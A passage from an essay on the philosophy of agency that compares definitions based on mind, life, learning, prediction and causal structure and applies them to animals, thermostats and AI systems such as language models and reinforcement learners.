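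Some invented figures show how appearance affects the two kinds of error. Assume that we have an independent way to tell which machines are agents, and that people call them agents at these rates:

| Appearance | Machines that are agents | Machines that are not agents |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly face | 90% | 60% |
| Plain box | 40% | 5% |

When the machine has a friendly face, a "yes" is weak evidence because it is only one and a half times as likely if the machine is an agent as if it isn't (90% against 60%). A "no" is stronger evidence, since it is four times as likely if the machine isn't an agent (40% against 10%). When the machine is a plain box, a "no" is weak evidence because people say it of 60% of the agents as well as 95% of the non-agents, but a "yes" is eight times as likely if the machine is an agent (40% against 5%). If people are anything like this, the judgments to discount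 are a "yes" about the friendly robot and a "no" about the hospital's program. Someone who sees only the column of text and still says that the program is trying to get the gloves delivered should be taken seriously.

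## Definitions that draw the line by mind, life or learning

Once we have discounted the unreliable judgments about machines, we can assess any definition of agency by whether it explains the difference between behaving and being an agent, and by how far it departs from what people already count as agents. Some of the best-developed definitions base the difference on an agent's mind, on how a living thing sustains itself, or on what the agent has learned.

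### Beliefs and desires as causes

The standard theory explains why we ask for the patient's reasons for the kick but not for the knee jerk. A belief and a desire caused the kick, but they didn't cause the knee jerk.

In 1992 the philosopher David Velleman complained that the theory leaves out the agent. It describes a desire and a belief causing a movement, and the person seems to be only the place where this happens. He called this the problem "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". One of his examples is an addict who injects heroin while knowing that it would be better to resist. Another is someone who says afterwards, "It was my resentment speaking, not I." In both cases a belief and a desire cause the behaviour, as the theory requires, but the person does not fully take part in it. Velleman proposed adding another mental state that plays the agent's role whenever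 somebody acts in the full sense, and he suggested that this state was the desire to act in accordance with reasons.

In *Agency and Alienation*, Jennifer Hornsby thinks no such addition can help. If a series of happenings inside a person doesn't amount to her doing anything, one more happening won't change that. She thinks the problem comes from a mistaken picture of actions. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had asked readers to view the world as a stream of events that cause one another, and he could find nobody in it who does anything. Hornsby replies that an action is someone's doing something, so no agent has to be connected to it afterwards. When a driver slams on her brakes, the action is her slamming them on, so anyone who has identified the action has already identified the driver.

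Her own account is that a woman raises her arm intentionally if she tries to raise it, she exercises her capacity to raise it in trying, and the arm goes up because she tries. The second condition excludes a case in which she tries but a neuroscientist then steps in and makes her arm go up. It also excludes anarchic hand syndrome, a rare result of brain injury in which a person's hand moves against her will.

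Hornsby admits that this account is circular. It follows usage closely but doesn't explain much. Saying that Frankfurt's spider exercises a capacity to walk doesn't distinguish it from the clockwork toy, which can walk too. To distinguish them, we would need to know what makes a capacity the kind that an agent exercises, and Hornsby doesn't think this can be analyzed in other terms.

A defender of the standard theory can object that she gives up too early. A list of the position and speed of every bird above a field doesn't mention a flock, but there may still be one. In the same way, a person's acting might simply be beliefs, desires and movements in the right arrangement, even if a description of them never mentions the person. This seems more plausible than the claim that no arrangement of events could amount to an action. But the defender still has to say which arrangement is right, which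 is hard, as Davidson's example of the climber shows.

Everyone in this dispute agrees that a theory of action must distinguish acting from mere happening. Velleman thinks the standard theory falls short because the states it describes might amount only to something happening in a person, and Hornsby rejects his repair for the same reason. The defender who talks about flocks thinks the theory can draw the distinction, but agrees that it would fail if it couldn't. This agreement supports Dung's claim that the contrast is part of what a notion of agency is for, though mainly for the contrast within a life, since Velleman and Hornsby are arguing mainly about adult humans.

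The standard theory does less well with the contrast between systems. A theorist who sets as high a standard for belief as Davidson did has to deny that cats act, against settled judgment. If she sets a lower standard, she can include the cat and perhaps the spider, but then the line between agents and other things depends mostly on her theory of belief. Hornsby can include animals more easily because she holds that they exercise capacities of their own, although drives and instincts explain more of what they do, and reasons less.

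### Three conditions drawn from living things

Other theorists start with the simplest organisms. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde adopted a standard much like Dung's. They wanted a definition that captures what "agent" means in science and everyday life but is also precise enough for research, and they acknowledged that these aims are in tension. After comparing definitions from AI, robotics and biology, they settled on the idea of a system that does something by itself according to goals or norms. They divided this idea into three conditions, which they consider necessary and jointly sufficient.

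The first is individuality. An agent has to mark itself off from its surroundings, without depending on an observer to draw the boundary. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A living cell continually rebuilds itself and the membrane that encloses it. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that the boundary can't always depend on an observer, because the observer is an agent too and would need a second observer to draw her boundary, and so on without end.

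They call the second condition interactional asymmetry, which means that the agent is a source of activity and doesn't merely undergo what its surroundings do to it. This is hard to state exactly. An agent doesn't always supply the energy for what it does, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Nor can we always find the agent by checking whose changes come first and predict the rest. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way until they hit the water. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look at who changes the conditions of the interaction. Let *S* be the state of the system, *E* the state of its environment, and *Q* the conditions under which the two affect each other:

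*dS/dt* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

*dE/dt* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

So far the relation is symmetrical, since each side affects the other. What distinguishes an agent is that for some period *T* it also changes one or more of the conditions, *p*:

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), during *T*

While the diver stands on the cliff, the rock supports her. She removes that support by tensing her legs and jumping, and gravity then pulls her down. The period *T* can be short, so an agent doesn't have to be in control all the time. But a man who walks off the edge in the dark also removes his support by moving his legs, so this requirement alone can't separate actions from accidents.

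The third condition, normativity, is that the system regulates the interaction according to its own goals or norms, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet can't fail to follow its orbit, but a bacterium can fail to find sugar and will die if it keeps failing. Some outcomes are therefore good or bad for the bacterium itself, regardless of what any observer wants from it.

Barandiaran and colleagues test the conditions on five cases, and in each they ask whether the system is the agent of that particular interaction.

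| Case | An individual? | The source of the interaction? | Follows its own norms? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell that takes in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium that swims towards food as its metabolism requires | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

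A single definition therefore covers both the contrast within a life, as with the tremor, and the contrast between systems, as with the gas. It also gives the kind of positive account of simple agents that Pacherie wanted. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran describes the difference as one in which actions replace events, norms replace laws, and goals replace equilibria. For example, a stone rolling downhill comes to rest where the forces on it balance, but a bacterium at equilibrium with its surroundings is dead.

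Shivering, which the table doesn't include, is a harder case. A cold person's body produces the movement with its own energy, adjusts it to the temperature and keeps itself alive by doing so, which seems to meet all three conditions. Yet shivering isn't something she does in the way that putting on a coat is. Barandiaran and colleagues partly answer this by requiring the agent to drive itself as a whole, rather than be driven by some local mechanism. That may exclude the knee jerk, which depends on a short pathway through the spinal cord, but it less clearly excludes shivering, which the brain coordinates in muscles all over the body. They could say that the organism shivers and the person doesn't, but then they would need a further condition to explain what makes something the person's action.

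### Whether language models meet the conditions

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) applied the conditions to language models such as the one behind ChatGPT and concluded that these models fail two conditions and meet the third only in part.

A language model isn't an individual in the required sense, because people build it and keep it running, and nothing it writes helps maintain it. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard even to identify the supposed agent. It might be the text passing through the network, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs.

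The model also has no norms of its own. Engineers choose the measure of error that drives its training, and nothing is at stake for the model if it answers badly. As evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros point out that models could often find mistakes in an earlier answer when a user asked them to, but otherwise kept building on them.

Barandiaran and Almendros give a more mixed verdict on interactional asymmetry. They compare a bare model, which waits for a prompt and then replies, to something rolling downhill. But each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, and if engineers add memory, planning and tools, the system can partly shape its own course. Barandiaran and Almendros, who describe ChatGPT as "a library-that-talks", still call what such a system does an "operation", which outsiders define by its result, and not an "action", which the agent defines for itself.

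Some of this evidence is out of date. According to the 2026 revision of Chai and Railton's working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), most modern AI agents have components for reasoning, planning, memory and continual adaptation. The reasoning models they describe use feedback from the outside world as they work, so such systems can no longer be reliably identified by their failure to notice a mistake until a user points it out. But Barandiaran and Almendros's main reasons don't depend on how well a system performs. A program that corrects all its errors still doesn't keep itself in existence, and people still decide what counts as an error.

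### Whether excluding machines follows usage

The three conditions don't exclude machines as such. The definition is modelled on a living cell, but Barandiaran and colleagues describe an agent more generally, as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. They say explicitly that such an organisation need not be a living organism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary is stricter because it also requires a metabolism. Barbara Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, also notes that the conditions don't mention being alive, and she uses them to ask whether groups, or people combined with their machines, can be agents. The objection to counting a chess program as an agent is that playing chess does nothing to keep the program going.

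Many biologists would agree with the exclusion, although Desmond and Huneman ask in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency* whether the agency that biologists ascribe to bacteria and plants is real or a useful fiction. The AI industry would reject the exclusion.

Everyday usage seems to support neither. If you discovered that your neighbour of twenty years was made in a factory, and that technicians replace her worn parts and recharge her every night, you might wonder whether she has feelings. But you would hardly conclude that she had never closed her front door or waved to you. This suggests that sustaining oneself isn't part of what people ordinarily mean by acting, even though every agent they have been sure of so far was alive.

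Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the neighbour sustains herself in another way. They allow for agency above metabolism, in a network of habits that persists because the creature keeps acting on them. A philosopher who struggles to get a paragraph right helps to maintain herself as a philosopher. This extension is reasonable, but it weakens the case for excluding machines. A program that kept revising its own instructions and memories, and acted in ways that preserved them, might start to look like such a network.

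Requiring self-maintenance thus revises everyday usage, or at least settles a question that everyday speakers had left open. The requirement explains where an agent's goals come from, which is useful because the difference between a bacterium's need for sugar and a program's assigned task matters to biologists and perhaps to ethicists. But Barandiaran and Almendros could keep this explanation and overturn much less usage if they called bacteria "autonomous agents" and left open whether there are other kinds of agent. They already often write "autonomous agency", sometimes with "autonomous" in brackets.

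### Dretske's bird and the scarlet gilia

Fred Dretske proposed a definition that combines mind with learning. He held that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that thought governs behaviour only if the creature has learned to let it. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, states the theory as three conditions. A type of output *B* consists of actions if:

1. some type of internal state *R* is correlated with a feature *E* of the environment;
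2. the system learns to produce *B* when it is in an *R*-state;
3. it learns this partly because *R*-states are correlated with *E*.

Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. Because the state occurs with them, it gradually becomes connected to pecking, and the bird comes to pick out the red pellets. If the state had occurred with pebbles instead, pecking would have brought no reward and the bird wouldn't have learned to peck in response. Dretske therefore says that the state has come to represent red pellets, and that the bird now pecks because it "thinks" a red pellet is there, so what the thought is about helps to explain the pecking.

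The scarlet gilia resembles the bird in some ways. Something inside the plant must correspond to the time of year and cause its flowers to change, and the change is useful. But the plant didn't learn to make this change. Natural selection established the connection in its ancestors, so on Dretske's theory the plant behaves but doesn't act. The knee jerk isn't an action either, because nobody learns it. The learning requirement therefore distinguishes the bird from both cases, and it doesn't require the bird to be able to reflect or to have the concept of belief.

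Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning rather than from evolution or a designer. One answer is that without the requirement we would have to count plants and thermostats as agents. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying, and it does look like choosing the condition to get the desired list of agents.

Tim Räz (2016) argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that an agent must control what it does, and that it has control only if the mechanism producing its behaviour is its own. In his view, a mechanism becomes an agent's own through learning. He illustrates this with a simple program that plays a blocking game. An attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the program has to move the same way to block it. At first the program's moves are unrelated to the arrows. As successful blocks strengthen some connections over others, it comes to respond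 to what each arrow means. The designers didn't decide what it would do on seeing a left arrow, so to that extent they have given it control.

Requiring learning conflicts with some established usage. Räz accepts that nobody is an agent at birth, which some people would find natural. That is harder to accept for animals that can do a lot without practice, such as the many spiders that spin a good web at the first attempt. Under this requirement, if Frankfurt's spider never learned to walk, its crossing the table is no more an action than the movement of the spider whose legs the boy moves by strings. The requirement also conflicts with one of Dung's six virtues, origin-neutrality, which allows agents to come about through evolution or design as well as learning.

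### Butlin's objection from an image classifier

Dretske wrote in 1993 that nothing artificial could be genuinely intelligent, because intelligence has to come from learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since machines can learn. He objects that a machine can meet Dretske's conditions without seeming to be an agent.

AlexNet is a neural network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. It learned from pictures labelled with the correct category, a method called supervised learning. During training, AlexNet assigns a probability to each category for a picture, and a procedure then slightly adjusts the network's connections to make the correct label more probable next time. After a great many pictures, some pattern of activity inside AlexNet correlates with pandas and causes it to answer "panda". The network learned to respond to the pattern this way because the pattern correlates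 with pandas. All three of Dretske's conditions hold, so AlexNet acts whenever it labels a picture.

Butlin replies that AlexNet pursues no goal. It has a function, but so does a heart, and a heart isn't an agent. Even if we accept that AlexNet is an agent, Dretske's theory faces another objection. A dog that hears a bell before every meal comes to salivate at the sound. One of the dog's internal states correlates with the bell, and so with food, and the dog learns to salivate in that state because of the correlation. Dretske's conditions, as stated, seem to count the salivating as an action. Most people would say that the dog acts when it runs to the bowl but salivates involuntarily, so the conditions also misclassify some behaviour that an animal learns during its life.

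### Learning from later effects

Butlin's repair depends on the difference between supervised learning and reinforcement learning. AlexNet's feedback gives the correct label for the picture it has just classified, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. A reinforcement learning system receives only a reward, which doesn't show what the best choice would have been. Its choices also affect the situations it faces later. To do well, it has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can get more reward.

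Engineers achieve this in several ways, and Butlin's main example is Q-learning, which researchers used in 2015 to build a system that played Atari video games at a human level. The system keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward it can expect in the long run if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it calculates an error:

*R* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward the system has just received, *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is its estimate of the best action's value in the new situation, and *γ* is again the discount on later rewards. The first two terms together give a better-informed estimate of what the action was worth, and the third is the old estimate. The system raises the old estimate if the error is positive and lowers it if the error is negative.

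Suppose a game starts in situation 1, with two possible moves. "Grab" gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. "Wait" gives no reward but leads to situation 2, where the move "collect" gives a reward of 10 and ends the game. Suppose also that *γ* is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and the system corrects the whole error each time. When the game ends there is no next situation, so the middle term is 0.

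| Game | Move | *R* | *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*) | Old estimate | Error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grab | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Wait | 0 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Collect | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | Wait | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | Wait | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

In the second game waiting looks worthless, because the system doesn't yet know what situation 2 has to offer. Once it has collected the 10, it passes credit back to the move that made collecting possible. Waiting ends up with a value of 9 and grabbing with a value of 1, so the system waits, although waiting itself never pays anything. (After the first game, a system that always chose the move with the highest estimate would have gone on grabbing for ever, so designers make such systems try other moves now and then. In practice they also correct only part of each error, and the estimates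 approach 9 gradually.)

Butlin calls this kind of behaviour instrumental, because the system produces an output for what it makes possible later. On his definition, an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, through a process that includes learning. Second, that process must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it uses information about which inputs follow which outputs, and has the function of increasing some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole series of interactions.

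AlexNet fails the second condition, since nothing in its training concerns what its answers lead to. The salivating dog's response also fails if the dog would have learned it whatever salivating led to. A dog that has learned to fetch its lead because fetching it leads to a walk passes. Butlin can also explain why goals belong to whole agents and functions to their parts. A heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection favoured it for pumping. A system has a goal when we can explain what it does over a series of exchanges with its surroundings by what its outputs contribute to later success. It is the whole system that has these exchanges. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), a later paper, Butlin argues that systems that also use a model of their environment to search ahead can, in a reasonable sense, act for reasons.

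### Researchers' usage as evidence

Machine learning researchers call systems that learn by reinforcement "agents" but don't usually use the word for image classifiers, spam filters or translation programs. Butlin starts from this practice and presents his definition as vindicating it. His argument against Dretske also relies on usage. A definition that makes AlexNet an agent conflicts with what well-informed people say about AlexNet, and Butlin takes this as a reason to change the definition. This is the faithfulness Dung demands, with scientific usage as the standard. Chai and Railton likewise report that systems that recognise digits or objects "are not typically considered agents" because they only predict and categorise.

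Psychologists and neuroscientists now use ideas from reinforcement learning to explain how humans and other animals learn what things are worth and choose what to do. Researchers who call both a rat and a game-playing program agents may therefore have noticed a real similarity between them. Butlin's evidence would be weak if "agent" were only a label in a textbook diagram.

But researchers' usage is not consistent. Russell and Norvig's AI textbook treats a program that categorises satellite images, which differs little from AlexNet, as an agent. Butlin himself sometimes departs from the expert usage he appeals to. In a "bandit" problem, a system learns which of several levers gives the best reward, and pulling one lever never changes what the others offer. Researchers study these problems as part of reinforcement learning and call the pulls "actions". Butlin denies that systems for solving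 them are generally agents, because nothing they do affects what they face next. He thus treats usage as evidence, which a good explanation can outweigh, and Dung thinks theorists should do the same.

Butlin's emphasis on history leads to the largest departures from usage. Suppose engineers record everything a reinforcement learner does and use supervised learning to train a second system to copy it exactly, so that the two behave alike in every situation. Butlin says that only the first is an agent, because only its learning was sensitive to what its actions led to. He also accepts that a perfect replica of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, wouldn't be an agent at first. If the replica got up and kicked a ball, most onlookers would say it had kicked the ball, and they would still say so after hearing where it came from. His view of the copied system seems to conflict less with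 usage, since few people have a settled view about copied programs.

Butlin grants that his proposal still needs testing on living things. He would count it in the proposal's favour if it implied that most animals are agents and that most other organisms, and the parts of organisms, are not. Spiders are also a relevant case, because a creature whose movements all came from evolution, without learning, would fail his first condition.

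Butlin concluded in 2022 that a language model trained only to predict the next word isn't an agent. During that training, the model's guesses never affected what text came next, so it couldn't have learned to choose a word for the sake of what would follow, even though in use each word it produces becomes part of its input. But if engineers then train the model by reinforcement on tasks with many steps, where an early choice makes a later success possible, both of Butlin's conditions appear to hold. Barandiaran and Almendros would still not call it an agent, because the reward comes from the engineers.

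### Unity of purpose

A system could learn the value of its actions well and still undo with one action what it achieved with another. Nicholas Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2026), argues that most accounts of AI agency overlook this. In his example, he wants both food and his friends' good opinion, so he doesn't gorge himself at a buffet. This requires him to weigh the two goals against each other in a fairly stable way. If he put food first at one moment and his reputation first at the next, he would get little of either, however well he pursued each.

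Theorists who ascribe goals on the basis of behaviour, as Dennett does, can ascribe them only where behaviour is somewhat coherent, because without a consistent pattern there is nothing to interpret as a goal. Realists think that goals are states inside the system, so for them having goals does not guarantee coherence. A machine might contain a dozen real representations of goals, each connected to a good method of pursuing it, and still pursue them in ways that conflict. Shea therefore thinks that realists should count mechanisms for keeping goals consistent as a further dimension of agency. More sophisticated systems need these mechanisms more, because having more ways of choosing what to do creates more ways for their actions to conflict.

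He can't require perfect coherence, since he says substantial incoherence is normal in people. His proposal is best understood as filling a gap in other definitions. Dretske's and Butlin's conditions concern how a system came to produce its outputs, and do little to explain what makes several learned routines the work of one agent. Coherence also helps distinguish the patient's kick from the knee jerk. If a child ran in front of the ball, the patient would hold back the kick, because not hurting the child matters more than the game. The knee jerk is much less open to that kind of weighing. If the doctor taps the knee while somebody is standing too close, the leg may well swing anyway.

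Chai and Railton combine several of these ideas and decline to give a single definition. They use "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal organisation makes it capable of that process. To say what the process involves, they list seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

1. representing its surroundings, its own state and the behaviour open to it;
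2. having goals and directing its resources towards them;
3. assigning expected values to possible behaviour;
4. choosing on the basis of those values;
5. planning, and monitoring how the plan is going;
6. learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened;
7. doing all this more or less independently.

The list includes learning but not life, and it doesn't require beliefs of the kind that worried Davidson. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that a sponge larva is an agent, since it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. They say the same of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a room's layout and starts when it detects dust. Both differ from a grain of sand that a current carries along the same path, because the best explanation of what they do is that they use information and their own resources to accomplish something.

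This covers the contrast between systems well and explains why the capacities belong together, since a system needs them in combination to pursue a goal as circumstances change. It is less informative about the contrast within a life. The patient has all seven capacities in full while the doctor taps the knee, so we also need to know whether the patient used them to produce the movement. Chai and Railton's description of agency as a process at least allows for this, since the process can be absent from a particular movement of a very capable agent. The list also sets no threshold for how much of each capacity is enough. Chai and Railton remark that we don't think of a motion-sensitive light switch, which has only a fixed response to a stimulus, as having much agency, but without a threshold we can't tell whether it has a little or none.

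## Definitions that draw the line by prediction, causal structure or degree

A thermostat does slightly more than Chai and Railton's light switch. It turns the heating on when an open window cools the kitchen and off when the oven warms it, so the room stays near 20 degrees. Few people think a thermostat has beliefs, and it has no metabolism and has never learned anything, so definitions that rely on mind, life or learning mostly exclude it. It is harder to exclude with definitions based only on what a system does, or on how its behaviour depends on its surroundings.

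### Goals as a way to predict

For Dennett, a system has goals if ascribing them helps to predict what it does. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, grants that attributing beliefs to animals, infants or computers invites argument. According to the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark*, he sometimes applied the intentional stance even to a thermostat. On this view, the thermostat closes its switch because it perceives that the room is too cold, wants it warmer, and thinks that closing the switch will warm it.

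For something to count as having a goal, ascribing that goal to it has to predict its behaviour better, or more simply, than a mechanical description would. If true predictions were enough, almost everything would have a goal. Saying that a dropped stone wants to reach the ground correctly predicts that it falls. But Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that this supposed desire doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do.

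*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, the unity condition. A hungry animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells, and probably no single physiological explanation covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food gives them a common explanation. In a simple thermostat, a strip of metal bends as it cools and closes a switch. That one mechanism already explains everything the thermostat does, so saying that it "desires" warmth does not unify its behaviour any further.

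Someone might object that the test depends on how much the observer knows. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict people's movements from physics alone, without mentioning beliefs. In a passage reproduced in *The intentional stance*, he answered that these Martians would still miss objective patterns in human behaviour. This is a good reply about people, but it also strengthens the case for counting thermostats as agents. Some thermostats use a metal strip and others a chip, and an observer who described only their parts would miss that they all keep rooms at a steady temperature. So although an individual thermostat fails the unity condition, thermostats as a kind arguably pass it.

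### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg turned the comparison into a calculation. An observer records what a system receives and what it does. Under one group of hypotheses, the system is a device that follows a rule from inputs to outputs, and under the other, it is an agent that usually takes the best available step towards some goal. The observer gives the two groups equal prior probability, works out how probable each makes the record, and applies Bayes' rule.

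Suppose a robot makes five moves through a building. If it is heading for the exit, each of those moves had a probability of 0.9. If it is a device that turns left or right at random, each had a probability of 0.5. Then

*P*(agent | moves) = (½ × 0.9⁵) / (½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.5⁵) = 0.590 / (0.590 + 0.031) ≈ 0.95.

Now somebody suggests that the robot is a device that keeps close to the wall on its right, and this rule also gives each move a probability of 0.9. If the observer puts this device in place of the random one, the calculation becomes

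0.590 / (0.590 + 0.590) = 0.5.

A thousand more moves that both hypotheses predict equally well would leave the answer at 0.5. The robot's behavior was the same in both calculations. Its earlier score was high because the only alternative hypothesis was a poor one.

In the full method, the observer spreads the initial probability over many devices and many goals. If the wall-following rule is one of a hundred equally plausible devices, and the other 99 give each move a probability of 0.5, the observer still gives a probability of about 0.94 that the robot is an agent, because the wall-following rule started with only a hundredth of the initial probability assigned to devices. She would also have to divide the agents' share among possible goals, so the result depends partly on which hypotheses she considers and how she weights them.

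One way to set the weights is to halve a hypothesis's initial probability for every extra bit it takes to write down. This is how a machine that merely reacts can still be classified as an agent. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, includes a network that proposes moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. For the thermostat, the mechanical description "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting", so Orseau and colleagues place it "on the knife edge". A score near 0.5 means that describing the thermostat in terms of a goal has no clear advantage, not that it is half an agent.

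Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons.

| What the triangle did | Probability that it was an agent |
|---|---|
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Almost 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Almost 1 |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Almost 0 |
| Turned whenever it came to a wall | Almost 0 |
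| Moved at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

These are mostly the answers an onlooker would give. But the method's only candidate goals were reaching each of the four balloons. Avoiding walls was not among them, so the experiment can't show that the rule about turning explains the behavior better than that goal would. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

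The method can also compare different movements by the same person. "The leg swings when something taps below the knee" predicts the knee jerk as well as any goal could. A kick at a ball changes with the ball's position, so a goal predicts it better than any simple rule about stimuli. Shivering is more like the thermostat, since "shiver when cold" and "keep the body warm" are about equally simple. This result is perhaps right, since people also find shivering hard to classify.

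### What would happen if actions had different effects

A record of behaviour shows what happened, but not what would have happened in other circumstances. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau's approach might count a rock as an agent if it happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The example seems unfair, because "it stays where it is" predicts the rock's behaviour at least as well as any goal does. A stronger example is a toy car with a fixed program that happens to steer it through a long, irregular maze to a balloon. Reaching the balloon may well be the simplest summary of the route, even though somebody who moved the balloon would find that the car drove the same way.

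Kenton and colleagues make this kind of experiment part of the definition. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing what to do, if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

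0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

The experimenters can then change where the cheese usually is, or how the ice works.

| Situation | Chance of cheese if the mouse tries to go right | If it tries to go left |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 70% | 30% |
| The cheese is on the right only 10% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| The mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that wants cheese and has had a chance to learn about the change will go left in the second and third situations, while the toy car would carry on as before. Further experiments can separate the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenters make getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, because it cared about the ice only because of the cheese.

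This definition seems to capture something a good account of action needs. The patient in the park would stop kicking the ball on learning that somebody had replaced it with a painted rock, but the knee-jerk reflex would occur however bad the consequences.

By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent by itself. If a technician rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold, and makes the room colder. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. In reinforcement learning, they likewise count the training process as an agent, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy. The finished policy usually isn't an agent, because engineers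 freeze it and it no longer adapts.

Both answers differ from the usage of machine learning researchers, who normally call the trained program the agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this difference as an insight. They argue that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them, so people who look for goal-directed behaviour often have to include the creator.

Including the creator creates a problem that they don't discuss. If hawkmoths had preferred darker flowers, natural selection would probably have changed the scarlet gilia's colour differently. The plant together with its evolutionary history therefore passes the test, and so does the knee jerk together with the history of the reflex. Nearly everything with a function then becomes part of an agent, and the difference between acting and merely behaving disappears. If we leave the creator out, the test draws that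 distinction well but may exclude creatures that act on fixed instinct. To pass, Frankfurt's spider would have to be able to adjust its walk when its steps stopped taking it where it was going.

Language models complicate the answer about frozen policies. Engineers usually stop adjusting a model's internal numbers before they release it. Yet if a user tells the model that the "save" and "delete" commands have changed places, it may swap them in its next step. One could say that the model has adapted its policy, or that it always had a single policy that covered such messages. The same question arises for a person who swaps the commands after hearing the same news, since her brain presumably already had a settled way of responding to news.

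### Whether agency depends on the frame

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the agents their method finds depend on the choice of variables. In one of their examples, a learning system has a "critic" that estimates how much reward each action will bring and an "actor" that picks the action the critic rates highest. In a detailed model, these are two agents with different aims, because the critic aims for accurate estimates and the actor aims for high ratings from the critic. A coarser model of the same system contains one agent, whose aim is reward. Their method also merges a human and a robot assistant into one agent if the two share a goal, though they regard this as a mistake to correct.

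*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) found a more awkward case for Kenton's method, which needs "mechanism variables" to represent how other variables affect one another. The method finds an agent when a modeller includes these variables, but not when the modeller describes essentially the same system without them. The paper avoids this problem by using ordinary causal models, which don't treat such variables separately.

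Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, draw a general conclusion from such cases. They start from Barandiaran's conditions, which they divide into four, and argue that nobody can apply any of them without making a further choice:

- Where the system ends. A person exploring a dark room with a stick may or may not include the stick.
- Which causes to consider. As in Kenton's method, this can determine whether the system counts as the source of what it does.
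- What makes a goal meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly achieves the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.
- Which changes count as adapting. A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output is enough, and not if adapting means changing the rule.

Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame, and conclude that a system is an agent only relative to one. They support the third point with a result about inferring a machine's rewards from its behaviour. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with anything the machine does, because every choice is then equally good. An observer therefore can't identify a goal from behaviour without adding some principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

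The four points aren't equally convincing. The example of the person with the stick doesn't answer Barandiaran's point that a living cell builds its own boundary, since her body maintains itself and the stick doesn't. Abel and colleagues also call the choices "arbitrary", which is a stronger claim than calling them necessary. Whether a train passenger is moving depends on whether we measure her speed against the carriage or the track, but it doesn't follow that any answer will do, or that she and someone walking past her seat are moving alike. Similarly, the kick and the knee jerk can differ in every frame that is useful for studying people. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but mention Dennett's test of usefulness as one possibility. They also grant that their argument is philosophical and that a formal proof is still to come.

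### Why behaviour may not be enough

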